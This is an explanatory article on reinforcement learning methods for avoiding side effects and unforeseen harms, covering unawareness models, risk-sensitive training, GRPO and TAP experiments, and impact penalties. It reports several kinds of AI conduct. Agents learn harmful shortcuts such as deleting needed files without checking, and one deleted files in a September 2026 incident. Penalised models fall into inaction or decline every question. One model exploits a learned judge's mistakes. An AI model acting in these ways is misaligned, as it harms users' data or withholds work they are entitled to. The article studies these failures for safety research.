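In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out some possibilities, and their probability passes to those that remain. In reverse Bayesianism, a newly discovered possibility takes probability from the old ones, whose probabilities stay in the same proportion to one another. Suppose someone who has never heard of hail gives sun a probability of 60 per cent and rain 40 per cent. On learning about hail, they give it 10 per cent. Sun then falls to 54 per cent and rain to 36 per cent, so sun is still one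 and a half times as likely as rain. The rule does not specify how much probability hail should get.

Several reinforcement learning models let the agent become aware of new states and actions over time. In all of them, the full sets of states and actions exist from the start, as does the full reward function, but the agent begins with an incomplete copy of the states and actions. These models therefore represent the agent's ignorance. If a robot's designer left vases out of the reward function, learning about vases will not make the robot more careful with them.

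In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) study an agent that doesn't know all the actions open to it, like someone who starts a video game knowing only about the arrow keys. They give the agent an "explore" action, which never changes the state but may reveal another action. They write D(1, t) for the chance that the t-th attempt to explore succeeds, given that one action remains to be found and all earlier attempts have failed.

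The agent can learn to act almost optimally if the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … grows without limit. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee this, however long it runs.

In their example, D(1, t) is 1/(t + 1)², so the first attempt has a 1/4 chance of success, the second 1/9 and the third 1/16. The chance that the first t attempts all fail is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which simplifies to (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)) and never falls below one half. The table compares this case with two others in which the sum grows without limit.

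| Attempts so far | Chance of discovery if D = 1/(t + 1)² | If D = 1/(t + 1) | If D = 1% every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | 45% | 91% | 10% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 99% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 49.95% | 99.9% | 99.996% |

An agent with a steady 1 per cent chance starts far behind but eventually overtakes both others. Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, restate the condition for learning in a reasonable time (polynomial in the size of the problem). The sum of the chances over the first T attempts must grow at least as fast as some multiple of the logarithm of T. The middle case just meets this condition.

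These results concern useful actions that the agent might miss, whereas side effects come from outcomes that it doesn't expect. Halpern and colleagues regard unfamiliar states as a minor difficulty, because the agent can apply standard methods once it reaches one. Their algorithm, URMAX, encourages the agent to try any action it has not tried often enough by assuming that the action would earn the highest possible reward. This works well for learning a video game, but it is dangerous when the agent is learning what the commands on a computer do.

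Rong and colleagues used URMAX to teach a simulated humanoid robot to walk. In one 24-hour trial, the robot searched among about 282 billion possible movements and found 89 useful ones. Across all their trials, the best gait was backwards, which they had not expected. They counted a movement as useful only if the robot did not fall over, and their general definition excludes actions that destroy the robot or leave it out of control. Neither condition excludes movements that harm people or objects the robot might walk into.

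### Advice from an expert

*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) relies on advice rather than lucky discoveries to make an agent aware of what it hadn't foreseen. In the opening example, an agent prescribes a drug, and a senior pharmacologist objects that the patient has a newly discovered genetic trait that makes the drug harmful. The agent could not have looked for the trait because it didn't know the trait existed.

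The expert steps in when the agent is doing badly and names a better action. The agent can also work out for itself that something is missing. If the expert recommends an umbrella on one occasion and a sun hat on another, and the two occasions look identical to the agent, it infers that there is a difference it can't see and asks what it was. It asks a similar question when the features it knows can't explain the rewards it has received. After learning about a new feature, it assigns a small share of probability to explanations that involve the feature and keeps the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, much as in reverse Bayesianism.

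Innes and Lascarides prove that the gap between the agent's performance and the best possible eventually falls within the expert's tolerance, provided that every feature matters to the best policy. They tested the method on a robot that fetches coffee and on a factory task with 774,144 combinations of state and action. The coffee robot began with only one action, moving, and one feature, whether its owner had coffee, and soon learned the rest. With a more tolerant expert, however, it typically never learned that it could take an umbrella, because getting wet reduced its reward only slightly and the expert did not mention the umbrella.

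The proof requires an expert who knows everything about the task, always cooperates and never makes a mistake. Such an expert could warn a cleaning robot about wet mops and electrical outlets, but real experts could not warn it about a reaction between its cleaning fluid and a residue that nobody knows is there.

### A regret bound for unknown states

In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that, when it reaches a state not on its list, adds the state and gives it the average value of those it already knows. If three known states have values of 2, 4 and 9, the new one starts at 5. The agent then corrects this value through experience.

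They measure performance by total regret, which adds up the gap between the optimal policy's expected reward and that of the agent's policy over all episodes. For T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, they prove that total regret is very probably no larger than about

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

This bound leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. The middle term doesn't depend on the number of episodes, and the other two grow with its square root. In the long run, quadrupling the number of episodes roughly doubles the bound on total regret, so the bound on average regret per episode roughly halves and approaches zero as the number of episodes grows.

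The first two terms are the bound for an existing algorithm that knows all the states from the start. The third is added because the new algorithm has to discover them. Zhu and colleagues say that their bound matches the existing one when H is no larger than A/S, but this requires at least as many actions as states, and many more if the episodes are long. In a task with 100 states, five actions and ten steps per episode, the third term is about 14 times the first. The actual effect of having to discover the states may be smaller, since this is only an upper bound.

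The proof also assumes a "homeland condition", under which, with high probability, no undiscovered state is worth more than the average known state. The algorithm needs this because it relies on optimistic estimates. If it set the value of a good state too low, it might never return to correct the estimate. But the condition doesn't limit how bad an undiscovered state can be. The agent gives an undiscovered disastrous state the same average value as any other, and learns that it is disastrous by entering it.

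Exploration risks little in the model because every episode returns the agent to the same starting state. Zhu and colleagues illustrate their method with a spacecraft that leaves its home planet to explore. If it crashed, it would lose at most one episode's reward and start the next at home.

Another assumption rules out permanent damage. Whatever the agent does, it must have some minimum chance of moving from any state to any other in a single step. With 10,000 episodes of ten steps, and a 5 per cent chance that the overall guarantee fails, the formula sets this minimum at about 0.4 per cent. If a robot broke a vase, every step it took afterwards would have at least a 0.4 per cent chance of making the vase whole again. The proof depends on this assumption to show that the agent will probably discover every state within √T episodes, or 100 here. The bound therefore describes how quickly an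 agent can learn about surprises it can undo, and is almost no help with irreversible ones, such as the permanent deletion of someone's files.

### Putting a value on surprise

If the damage may be permanent, the agent has to take a surprise into account before it happens. Halpern and colleagues include a model of this in *Unintended Consequences*, similar to later work by Karni and Vierø on people who know that they are unaware of something. The agent can't describe the surprise, but it estimates the chance ξ(a) that action a will lead to one. It also has a single figure, v\*, for what a surprise would be worth. The value of the action is then

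ξ(a) v\* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (the action's value if nothing surprising happens)

Suppose a quick cleanup script is worth 10 points if all goes as expected and has a 5 per cent chance of a surprise. A slower method is worth 8 points and has a 1 per cent chance. If v\*, the value assigned to a surprise, is −100, the script is worth 4.5 points and the slower method about 6.9, so the agent chooses the slower method. If v\* is +100, the figures are 14.5 and 8.9, and the agent prefers the script partly because it might lead to a surprise. The same formula can therefore describe caution or curiosity, depending on the sign of v\*.

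A designer could set v\* very low without a particular harm in mind, so the formula can in principle cover harms that neither the designer nor the agent could name. But in this model the agent has to estimate ξ(a) itself, and a low v\* has little effect if that estimate is close to zero. The agent that deleted the files in September 2026 would probably have estimated a very small chance of surprise from its own script.

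## Why does training on average reward miss rare or unlisted harms?

An agent could learn during training that its scripts sometimes go badly wrong. Whether this changes its behaviour depends on how the training method weighs a rare disaster against many successes. Most methods maximise average reward, which gives little weight to rare harms and none to harms that never affect the reward.

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old files. If the agent deletes them without checking, it earns 1 point in 90 per cent of cases. In the other 10 per cent, it also deletes something the user needed and earns 0. If it checks first, it never deletes the wrong file, but the extra work lowers its reward to 0.8. Deleting without checking earns 0.9 on average, so training on average reward teaches the agent to skip the check.

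### Penalties and cost limits

The simplest remedy is a larger penalty. If the agent loses a further c points for each harmful deletion, it earns 0.9 − 0.1c on average by acting directly. Once c is above 1, that is less than the 0.8 it earns by checking first. But the agent still skips every check at a penalty of 0.9 and checks every time at 1.1, so a designer who would accept harm in one job in a hundred can't reliably get that rate from any fixed penalty.

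Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is a general weakness of fixed penalties, which set how much success can offset a given harm rather than how much harm is acceptable. Designers often have to find a suitable penalty by trial and error, with a full training run for each attempt. In one example, which concerned the size of a neural network rather than safety, finding a penalty that met the target took seven runs, while a method that used the target directly took one. Ramirez and colleagues also point out that lowering a penalty relaxes a safety requirement but can look like routine tuning.

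A constrained MDP states the acceptable amount of harm directly. As *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) defines it, this is an ordinary MDP with one or more added cost functions, each with a limit on its expected total. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that stay within every limit. A common way to find it uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is a penalty that the algorithm adjusts during training. With a single cost, the agent maximises

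J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

where J_R(π) and J_C(π) are the expected reward and cost of policy π, and d is the limit. The algorithm raises λ while the average cost is above d and lowers it while the cost is below.

Suppose each harmful deletion has a cost of 1 and the average cost per job is limited to 0.01. The best policy is then to act directly in one job in ten and check in the rest. This earns 0.81 on average and does harm in one job in a hundred. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a limit on the average offers no protection in any particular job. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) lists some stricter limits, which restrict the chance of a high cost or the cost in every state the agent visits.

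All of these methods need a cost function, so someone has to specify the harm first. Even some methods that block dangerous actions outright have this limitation. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained a filter that cut failures by a factor of at least 100 in two simulated control tasks, but they had to specify which states counted as failures.

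The harm also has to occur often enough in training for the algorithm to measure it. According to *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), methods for constrained MDPs are better suited to frequent costs than to violations caused only by rare events. If a harm occurs in one attempt in a thousand, there is a 60 per cent chance that a batch of 512 attempts will contain no example of it. When that happens, the measured cost is zero and the algorithm lowers λ.

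### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Another approach is to keep the reward but stop maximising its average. Amodei and colleagues mention several risk-sensitive objectives, including optimising the worst case and penalising variance. A common one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst outcomes. In the worst 20 per cent of jobs, acting directly earns 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so its CVaR at that level is 0.5. Checking has a CVaR of 0.8, so it is better by this measure.

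CVaR wastes a lot of experience, because if it covers the worst 5 per cent of attempts, the algorithm discards the other 95 per cent. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also describes "blindness to success", in which the agent may find a better strategy by chance, but the algorithm discards the attempts in which it worked. The waste was still a significant obstacle in January 2026, when *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* proposed a way to learn from all the attempts.

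A smoother alternative counts every outcome but gives bad ones more weight. It maximises the certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed reward that a cautious person would consider as good as the gamble. One way to describe such a person is with an exponential utility function, u(r) = −e^(βr), where a more negative β means more caution. With β = −2, a reward of 1 has a utility of about −0.135, and a reward of 0 has a utility of −1. The average utility of acting directly is then

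0.9 × (−0.135) + 0.1 × (−1) ≈ −0.222

For the cautious person, acting directly has the same utility as a guaranteed reward of 0.75, its certainty equivalent. Checking always earns 0.8, so they prefer it. They would accept a check that lowered their reward by up to about 0.25 points, whereas an agent maximizing average reward would accept a reduction of at most 0.1.

### Why a larger penalty may not help

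Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If a harm occurs in one attempt in a thousand, over 99 per cent of groups of eight attempts do not include it (0.999^8 ≈ 0.992). In those groups, attempts where the agent checks first earn the least reward, so training makes checking less likely.

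When a harm does occur, dividing by the standard deviation largely cancels any increase in the penalty. Suppose an agent makes a group of eight attempts. It acts directly and succeeds in four, checks first in three, and acts directly and does harm in one. The table shows how the advantages of these attempts change as the reward for the harmful one falls.

| Reward for the harmful attempt | Advantage of the harmful attempt | Advantage of each successful shortcut | Advantage of each check |
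|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.53 | +0.63 | 0 |
| −1 | −2.62 | +0.51 | +0.20 |
| −10 | −2.64 | +0.40 | +0.35 |
| −100 | −2.65 | +0.38 | +0.37 |

A larger penalty hardly changes the harmful attempt's advantage, because it also increases the standard deviation. As the penalty grows, the checks' advantage gets closer to that of the successful shortcuts but always stays below it.

If all five direct attempts succeed, rewards in the group differ only by the 0.2 points deducted for checking. Standardisation magnifies this difference, giving each direct attempt an advantage of +0.77 and each check −1.29. With a 10 per cent risk of failure per direct attempt, all five succeed in 59 per cent of such groups. On balance, training in this example favours direct attempts, however large the penalty for failure.

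Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *TAP* that if one attempt in a group of G does harm, its advantage approaches −√(G − 1) as the penalty grows. For a group of eight, this limit is about −2.65.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in models that may decline to answer a question. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4.5, a model should answer only when it is at least 82 per cent sure. But once the model answers so rarely that a group of sampled responses seldom contains more than one answer, GRPO treats every penalty as if it were 1 point. Training then encourages the model to answer whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure.

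Standardising the reward and each cost separately before combining them reduces the distortion. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) did this with a Lagrange multiplier for each cost. Their agents kept closer to the limits in a simple grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task.

### Tail-aware training

Dong and colleagues' method, Tail-Aware Post-training (TAP), replaces the average in GRPO with a version of the certainty equivalent. It standardises the rewards as GRPO does, then gives each attempt a weight w proportional to e^(−2z), where z is the standardised reward. The attempt's advantage is 1 − Gw, where G is the number of attempts in the group. In the group of eight with a reward of 0 for harm, the harmful attempt gets 97 per cent of the weight and an advantage of −6.8. Each check gets an advantage of +0.95 instead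 of 0.

Dong and colleagues tested TAP on tasks in which the user's request is harmless but the environment sometimes contains a hidden hazard. Their benchmark, SafeTask, has 1,295 such tasks from 64 areas of business, 377 of which they kept for testing. In one, the user asks an agent to retire three old tables of price changes. When the hazard is present, another department's nightly job still uses the tables, which also hold 1,126 prices that exist nowhere else. The shortcut usually takes two commands and the careful route seven. On average, a hazard is present in about 12 per cent of episodes.

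They also adapted CAPE-Bench, from *The Agent Knew* (2026). Its tasks come in pairs that differ in one fact, such as whether a policy lets the agent take a certain action. Dong and colleagues trained three open models on both benchmarks, with 32 attempts per group. The table shows how often each model did harm when a hazard was present.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with a cost limit | TAP |
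|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SafeTask | 91.6% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, CAPE-Bench | 31.2% | 86.3% | 91.4% | 0% |
| OLMo-3-7B, SafeTask | 84.8% | 99.3% | 97.2% | 81.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B, CAPE-Bench | 34.4% | 86.1% | 71.5% | 27.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, SafeTask | 78.9% | 99.0% | 96.8% | 56.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, CAPE-Bench | 50.6% | 98.6% | 67.6% | 25.4% |

Every model became more harmful than before training with GRPO and less harmful with TAP. The TAP models did not become safer by refusing to work. When no hazard was present, most of them completed slightly fewer tasks than the GRPO models, by five points at most. The two exceptions were on CAPE-Bench, where Qwen completed 95 per cent of tasks with TAP and 86 per cent with GRPO, while OLMo completed 75 per cent with TAP and 85 per cent with GRPO. On a third benchmark, where a customer may withdraw a request at the last moment, Qwen's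 rate of harm was 51.2 per cent before training, 55.2 per cent after GRPO and 3.1 per cent after TAP.

The alternatives did less well. Multiplying every negative reward by eight still left harm at 94 to 96 per cent on SafeTask. The cost limit, which used Girgis and colleagues' method, made a clear difference only for OLMo and Gemma on CAPE-Bench, and both still ended up more harmful than before training. Instructing the models to check before changing or deleting data reduced harm on SafeTask by 5 to 8 points, and for OLMo it worked slightly better than TAP. On CAPE-Bench, it slightly increased harm.

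These experiments show that GRPO teaches a shortcut when the shortcut earns more reward, but not how often that happens in real work. Dong and colleagues deliberately made checking reduce the reward enough that acting directly would earn more on average. In SafeTask, they also told Qwen and Gemma to use as few commands as possible. Most of the results come from a single training run. Qwen's 0 per cent on CAPE-Bench covers only four types of task, because the researchers kept only those in which the untrained model took the careful route at least occasionally.

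On SafeTask, the TAP version of Qwen still did harm in two thirds of the episodes with a hazard. When it ran each task 16 times, with hazards at their usual frequency, it did harm at least once in 60 per cent of tasks, down from 81 per cent before training.

TAP also barely distinguishes a mishap from a catastrophe, because it inherits GRPO's standardisation. In the group of eight, the harmful attempt has an advantage of −6.80 if harm earns 0 and −6.87 if it earns −1,000. When nothing goes wrong in a group, TAP discourages checking, because the attempts that check then earn the lowest rewards. Hazards in these experiments were common enough that most groups of 32 included some harm while the model still preferred the shortcut. If harm occurred only once in a thousand attempts, about 97 per cent of groups of that size would contain none.

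### The inaction trap

Penalties can also teach an agent to do nothing. If a robot loses points for breaking things and earns none for deliveries, its best policy is to stand still. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) call this the inaction trap. They trained a language model to prove theorems with a penalty for each faulty step and no reward for a finished proof. Its success rate fell to almost zero in all three runs because it could avoid every penalty by attempting nothing.

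Che and colleagues found something similar in models that lose points for wrong answers. Under certain conditions, training pushes such a model towards declining every question, even those it could still answer correctly. Meanwhile, its average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so a developer watching the reward would think training was going well.

Li and Shi avoid this problem by keeping the reward for finishing the task and penalising only specific actions that break a rule, such as running a destructive command. A simple program detects each violation. They also reward actions that comply with the rules and show the agent a few demonstrations early in training.

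Li and Shi tested the penalty on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a real computer system. Across five runs, a small model trained with the penalty averaged 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 when trained only on success. It also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of four, so it didn't reduce violations simply by doing less. But it completed only about one task in ten with either method, so the experiment provides little evidence about more capable agents, as Li and Shi acknowledge.

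The researchers wrote these rules by hand, so the method depends on what they could foresee. On one set of file-handling tasks, three general rules based on the type of each tool worked nearly as well as the handwritten ones. In simulated airline customer service, however, general rules soon led to inaction, because the agent could avoid breaking them by never taking a risky action.

Li and Shi also let a model judge its own actions during training. The model recognised every violation, with few false alarms, but still committed 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 when a program applied the rules. They attribute the higher rate to the false alarms, and warn that training against a learned judge encourages a model to exploit the judge's mistakes.

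### Harms that training does not contain

All of these methods change how much weight a harm has, so they only work if the training data contains some harm. If the agent clearing out files never deletes a needed one during training, acting directly earns 1 every time. The average is then 1, and so is the certainty equivalent for any β. The figures are the same if the agent does delete needed files but the designer's reward doesn't include the loss. Risk aversion therefore makes no difference when either the agent or the designer is completely unaware of the harm.

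Researchers can make a rare harm more common in training if they know how to produce it. On CAPE-Bench, for instance, Dong and colleagues included hazards in 40 per cent of training episodes, then weighted the episodes to represent a hazard rate of 10 per cent. For language models, the method in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) samples low-reward outputs more often, so that the model learns more from rare failures. This requires a reward function that already gives those failures low scores.

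Training for longer is a slow way to find rare harms. Each model's SafeTask training consisted of 20,480 attempts. A harm that occurred once in a million attempts would have had a 2 per cent chance of appearing during that training, and a harm that the simulated environment could not produce could not have appeared, however long the training ran.

An agent can also forget a harm it has learned to avoid, because its new experience no longer includes examples of it. In *Trial without Error* (2017), researchers penalised an agent for a "catastrophic" action in the video game Pong. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking that action in a given situation kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

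Good behaviour that never occurs in training is just as hard to reinforce. Li and Shi built a task in which an agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped these steps, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The agent never read the access file, even when its instructions included the rule, so it never earned a reward for it. Every method that relied on reward alone failed completely, but a single demonstration taught the agent the task.

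A habit learned from one harm may still protect an agent from others. An agent that learns to inspect folders before deleting them, for example, might avoid losses that nobody listed. SafeTask provides some evidence for this because its test tasks describe new situations, but their hazards work in the same ten ways as those in training. One of the ten is a name that seems to refer to a test system but leads to the live one, much like the junctions in the September 2026 incident. Training on such hazards might have taught the agent in that incident to check where the folders led. Dong and colleagues did not test whether the habit carries over to a kind of hazard missing from training.

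## How can an agent be penalised for side effects that nobody listed?

An impact penalty lowers the agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world, whatever the change is. The designer doesn't have to list the possible harms, because any damage is a change. This could help with harms that the agent's world-model predicts but the designer left out of the reward.

### Reward minus impact

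Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form. At each step, the agent receives

r(s, a) − β × d(actual state; baseline state)

Here r is the ordinary task reward. The baseline is the state that counts as no impact, d measures how far the actual state is from it, and β is a weight that the designer sets. Designers can choose the baseline and the distance measure separately, and impact penalties differ mostly in those two choices.

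A penalty, unlike a ban on all irreversible actions, still allows changes that the task requires. A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, so a ban would stop it from ever making one. With a penalty, the designer can set the weight β so that the penalty exceeds the small gain from walking through a vase instead of around it, but not the large reward for making the omelette.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same form, subtracting β times the rate of harm relative to a reference action. In that paper, someone has already decided what counts as harm, such as complications from surgery, but an impact penalty has to work without that decision.

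### Low-impact AI

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) introduced the idea of comparing the world with one in which the agent does nothing. They were worried about very powerful systems with harmless-sounding goals. An AI told to filter spam, for example, could do so by shutting down the internet. They proposed the utility function U = u − μR, where u is the goal, R is the impact and μ is the weight given to impact. They put an upper limit on u but not on R, so that no amount of success could make up for unlimited impact.

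One proposal uses as its baseline a world in which the AI never switched on. To define that world, it assumes that the starting signal passes through a wire with a tiny chance of failure. The AI can then compare its forecasts if the signal arrives with its forecasts if it doesn't.

The comparison has to ignore trivial differences, because any action moves some atoms and its effects spread. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who decides a close election partly because of the apricots. They don't want this to count as high impact, since the AI could not have predicted it. They therefore compare probabilities calculated in advance, using millions or even billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is

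R = max |P(v | AI on) − P(v | AI off)|

where v is any combination of values for those measurements. The measurements needn't matter in themselves. The hope is that an AI couldn't take over the world without disturbing some of them.

A strict penalty of this kind would also rule out large benefits. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, a low-impact AI would not aim the laser that could deflect it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using two AIs, each of which calculates one coordinate of the laser's aim and considers only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so giving the right coordinate has little impact. Since both AIs are actually on, the laser hits. This method fails if the AIs can see each other. All of this was a thought experiment, but later researchers built impact penalties into learning agents and ran them.

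### What should the agent compare the world with?

The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent started. It works well when only the agent changes the environment. Krakovna and colleagues use a small simulated restaurant to show what can go wrong when other things change too. A dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt, and a hungry person eats it when it reaches the end. The agent can reach its goal square equally fast whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the sushi exists. This counts as a loss relative to the starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by knocking the dish off the belt before the person gets it, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

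A baseline of inaction from the start removes this incentive. It is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the meal doesn't count as the agent's impact.

This baseline has a different fault, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In another version of the conveyor belt example, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase now counts as a departure from the baseline. Suppose the penalty for this is 1 point per step and 15 steps remain. The agent can avoid most of the 15-point penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break, and it still keeps the 50 points.

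*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a baseline that resets at every step. The agent compares the result of its latest action with what would have happened if it had done nothing at that step alone. It is penalised once for moving the vase. After that, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

But this stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. When the agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, so the agent isn't penalised. By the time the vase breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent isn't penalised then either. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the agent uses its world-model to simulate doing nothing from both the actual state and the baseline state, and compares the two futures. The vase breaks only in the future that starts from the actual state,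 so the agent is penalised when it puts the vase on the belt. This works only if the world-model predicts the breakage.

Even with accurate rollouts, an agent may have no incentive to prevent damage that its earlier action would cause. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives another example. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because the rollout simulates it doing nothing from then on, which would leave the door open. The penalty remains whether or not the agent closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by preventing it.

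For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues went back to recommending inaction from the start as the baseline. Under that baseline the vase stays intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door. Closing the door is also offsetting, since the agent undoes its own action, but people want it here because opening the door was only a means to an end. Rescuing the vase was the task itself, so the agent shouldn't undo it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest building this into the task reward by rewarding the agent for each step in which the vase is intact, rather than once for picking it up. At 3 points per step, for instance, the agent would lose more by breaking the vase than it would gain by avoiding a penalty of 1.

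### What counts as doing nothing?

Doing nothing in a grid world leaves the agent where it is, but a driver who does nothing on a winding road soon crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if side effects are measured against doing nothing, an agent driving a car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the coffee would also spill in the crash. Following the road would be a better baseline, but that definition works only for driving. Krakovna told the podcast AXRP (2021) that this problem is one obstacle to using such penalties in realistic settings.

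One alternative is to compare the agent with people. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy that compares the agent with one that hands every decision to a human, though the comparison is used to judge performance rather than impact. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers an AI that gives advice, and uses the person acting without that advice as the baseline. Researchers could in principle observe this baseline when the system is first used. But people's unaided skills get worse with disuse, so the original baseline gradually stops matching what they would do without the AI.

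Chance makes side effects harder to penalise. Suppose a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent shouldn't interfere when that happens, and it shouldn't break the vase on the other occasions. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the agent needs to know what would have happened this time if it had done nothing, not what would have happened on average. In a simulator, a designer can find out by replaying the same random events with the agent doing nothing, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this anywhere else.

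### Measuring the distance

One measure of distance is how difficult it would be to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps that the best policy takes to get from x to y. With γ at 1, R is simply the probability of ever getting there. The unreachability penalty is then

d = 1 − R(actual; baseline)

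Unreachability takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible action, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. It also fails to prevent an avoidable side effect in a puzzle where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right, where it can still be moved. Either way, the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting state. Unreachability is therefore 1 in both cases, so the agent takes the shorter path and leaves the box in the corner.

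Relative reachability looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

|S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over all of them. The penalty is the average loss of reachability, with any gains counted as zero. A box in the corner rules out many more states than a box by a wall, so the agent pushes the box to the right. Comparing state by state also penalises swaps. If the agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, it might have as many options as before, but it would have lost all those involving sushi.

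### When does the robot walk round the vase?

Suppose the room in the vase example has ten positions for the robot, and the vase is either intact or broken, which gives 20 states. The robot carries its box everywhere, so the box adds no states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all 20, since it could still break the vase later. After breaking it, the robot can reach only ten. With γ at 1, the relative reachability penalty is 10/20, or 0.5.

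Without a penalty, the straight route earned 6 points and the detour 4. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty for breaking the vase applies once, so the straight route earns 6 − 0.5β and the robot takes the detour if β is above 4. Under a baseline of inaction from the start, the penalty applies at every step while the vase is broken. If the vase breaks on the second of four steps, the penalty applies three times, for a total of 1.5β, and the robot takes the detour if β is above about 1.3.

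If the vase blocked the only route, the robot under the stepwise baseline would break it to deliver the box for any β below 12, and would stay put for any β above 12. So with β between 4 and 12, the robot breaks the vase only when it has no other way to deliver the box.

Such a range doesn't always exist. Suppose the detour damaged something else, with a distance of 0.4, and was worth only 4 − 0.4β. The robot would take the straight route and break the vase at any weight below 12, and do nothing at any weight above that. It would never choose the detour, although the detour does less damage than the straight route.

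Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer can choose the weight by starting with a strict penalty and relaxing it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had warned that, with this method, a designer might reduce the weight a million times with no result, and then the next reduction might take the AI straight from inaction to dangerous behaviour. They were concerned with very powerful systems, but the robot with the damaging detour shows how the same jump can occur in a simple problem.

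The relative reachability penalty also grows more slowly than the damage. Each extra vase doubles the number of possible states, so each breakage halves the number that the robot can still reach and adds less to the penalty than the one before.

| Vases broken | Unreachability penalty | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 |

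The second broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the first, and the tenth adds about 0.001. A robot that had already broken ten vases would have almost no reason to avoid breaking the next ninety.

If the robot could mend the vase, the penalty with γ at 1 would be zero. With γ at 0.99 and a repair that takes ten steps, the states with an intact vase become about 10 per cent less reachable, and the penalty is a little under 0.05. The drawback of setting γ below 1 is that the robot is also penalised slightly for ordinary movements that take it further from some states.

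Finally, the penalty would be 0.5 whether the agent broke an heirloom or permanently scratched the floor. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, and perhaps learning the weights from people. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna doubted that a penalty could be useful without any information about what people value. She mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which probably doesn't matter unless there was something special about the water.

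### Attainable utility preservation

Being able to reach a state is only one kind of ability. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues proposed, uses the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, each with its own reward function. The agent learns Q-values for all of them but pursues only its main task. Its reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

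where ∅ means doing nothing, the sums run over the other goals, and λ is the weight. Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty on a similar scale whatever the size of the Q-values.

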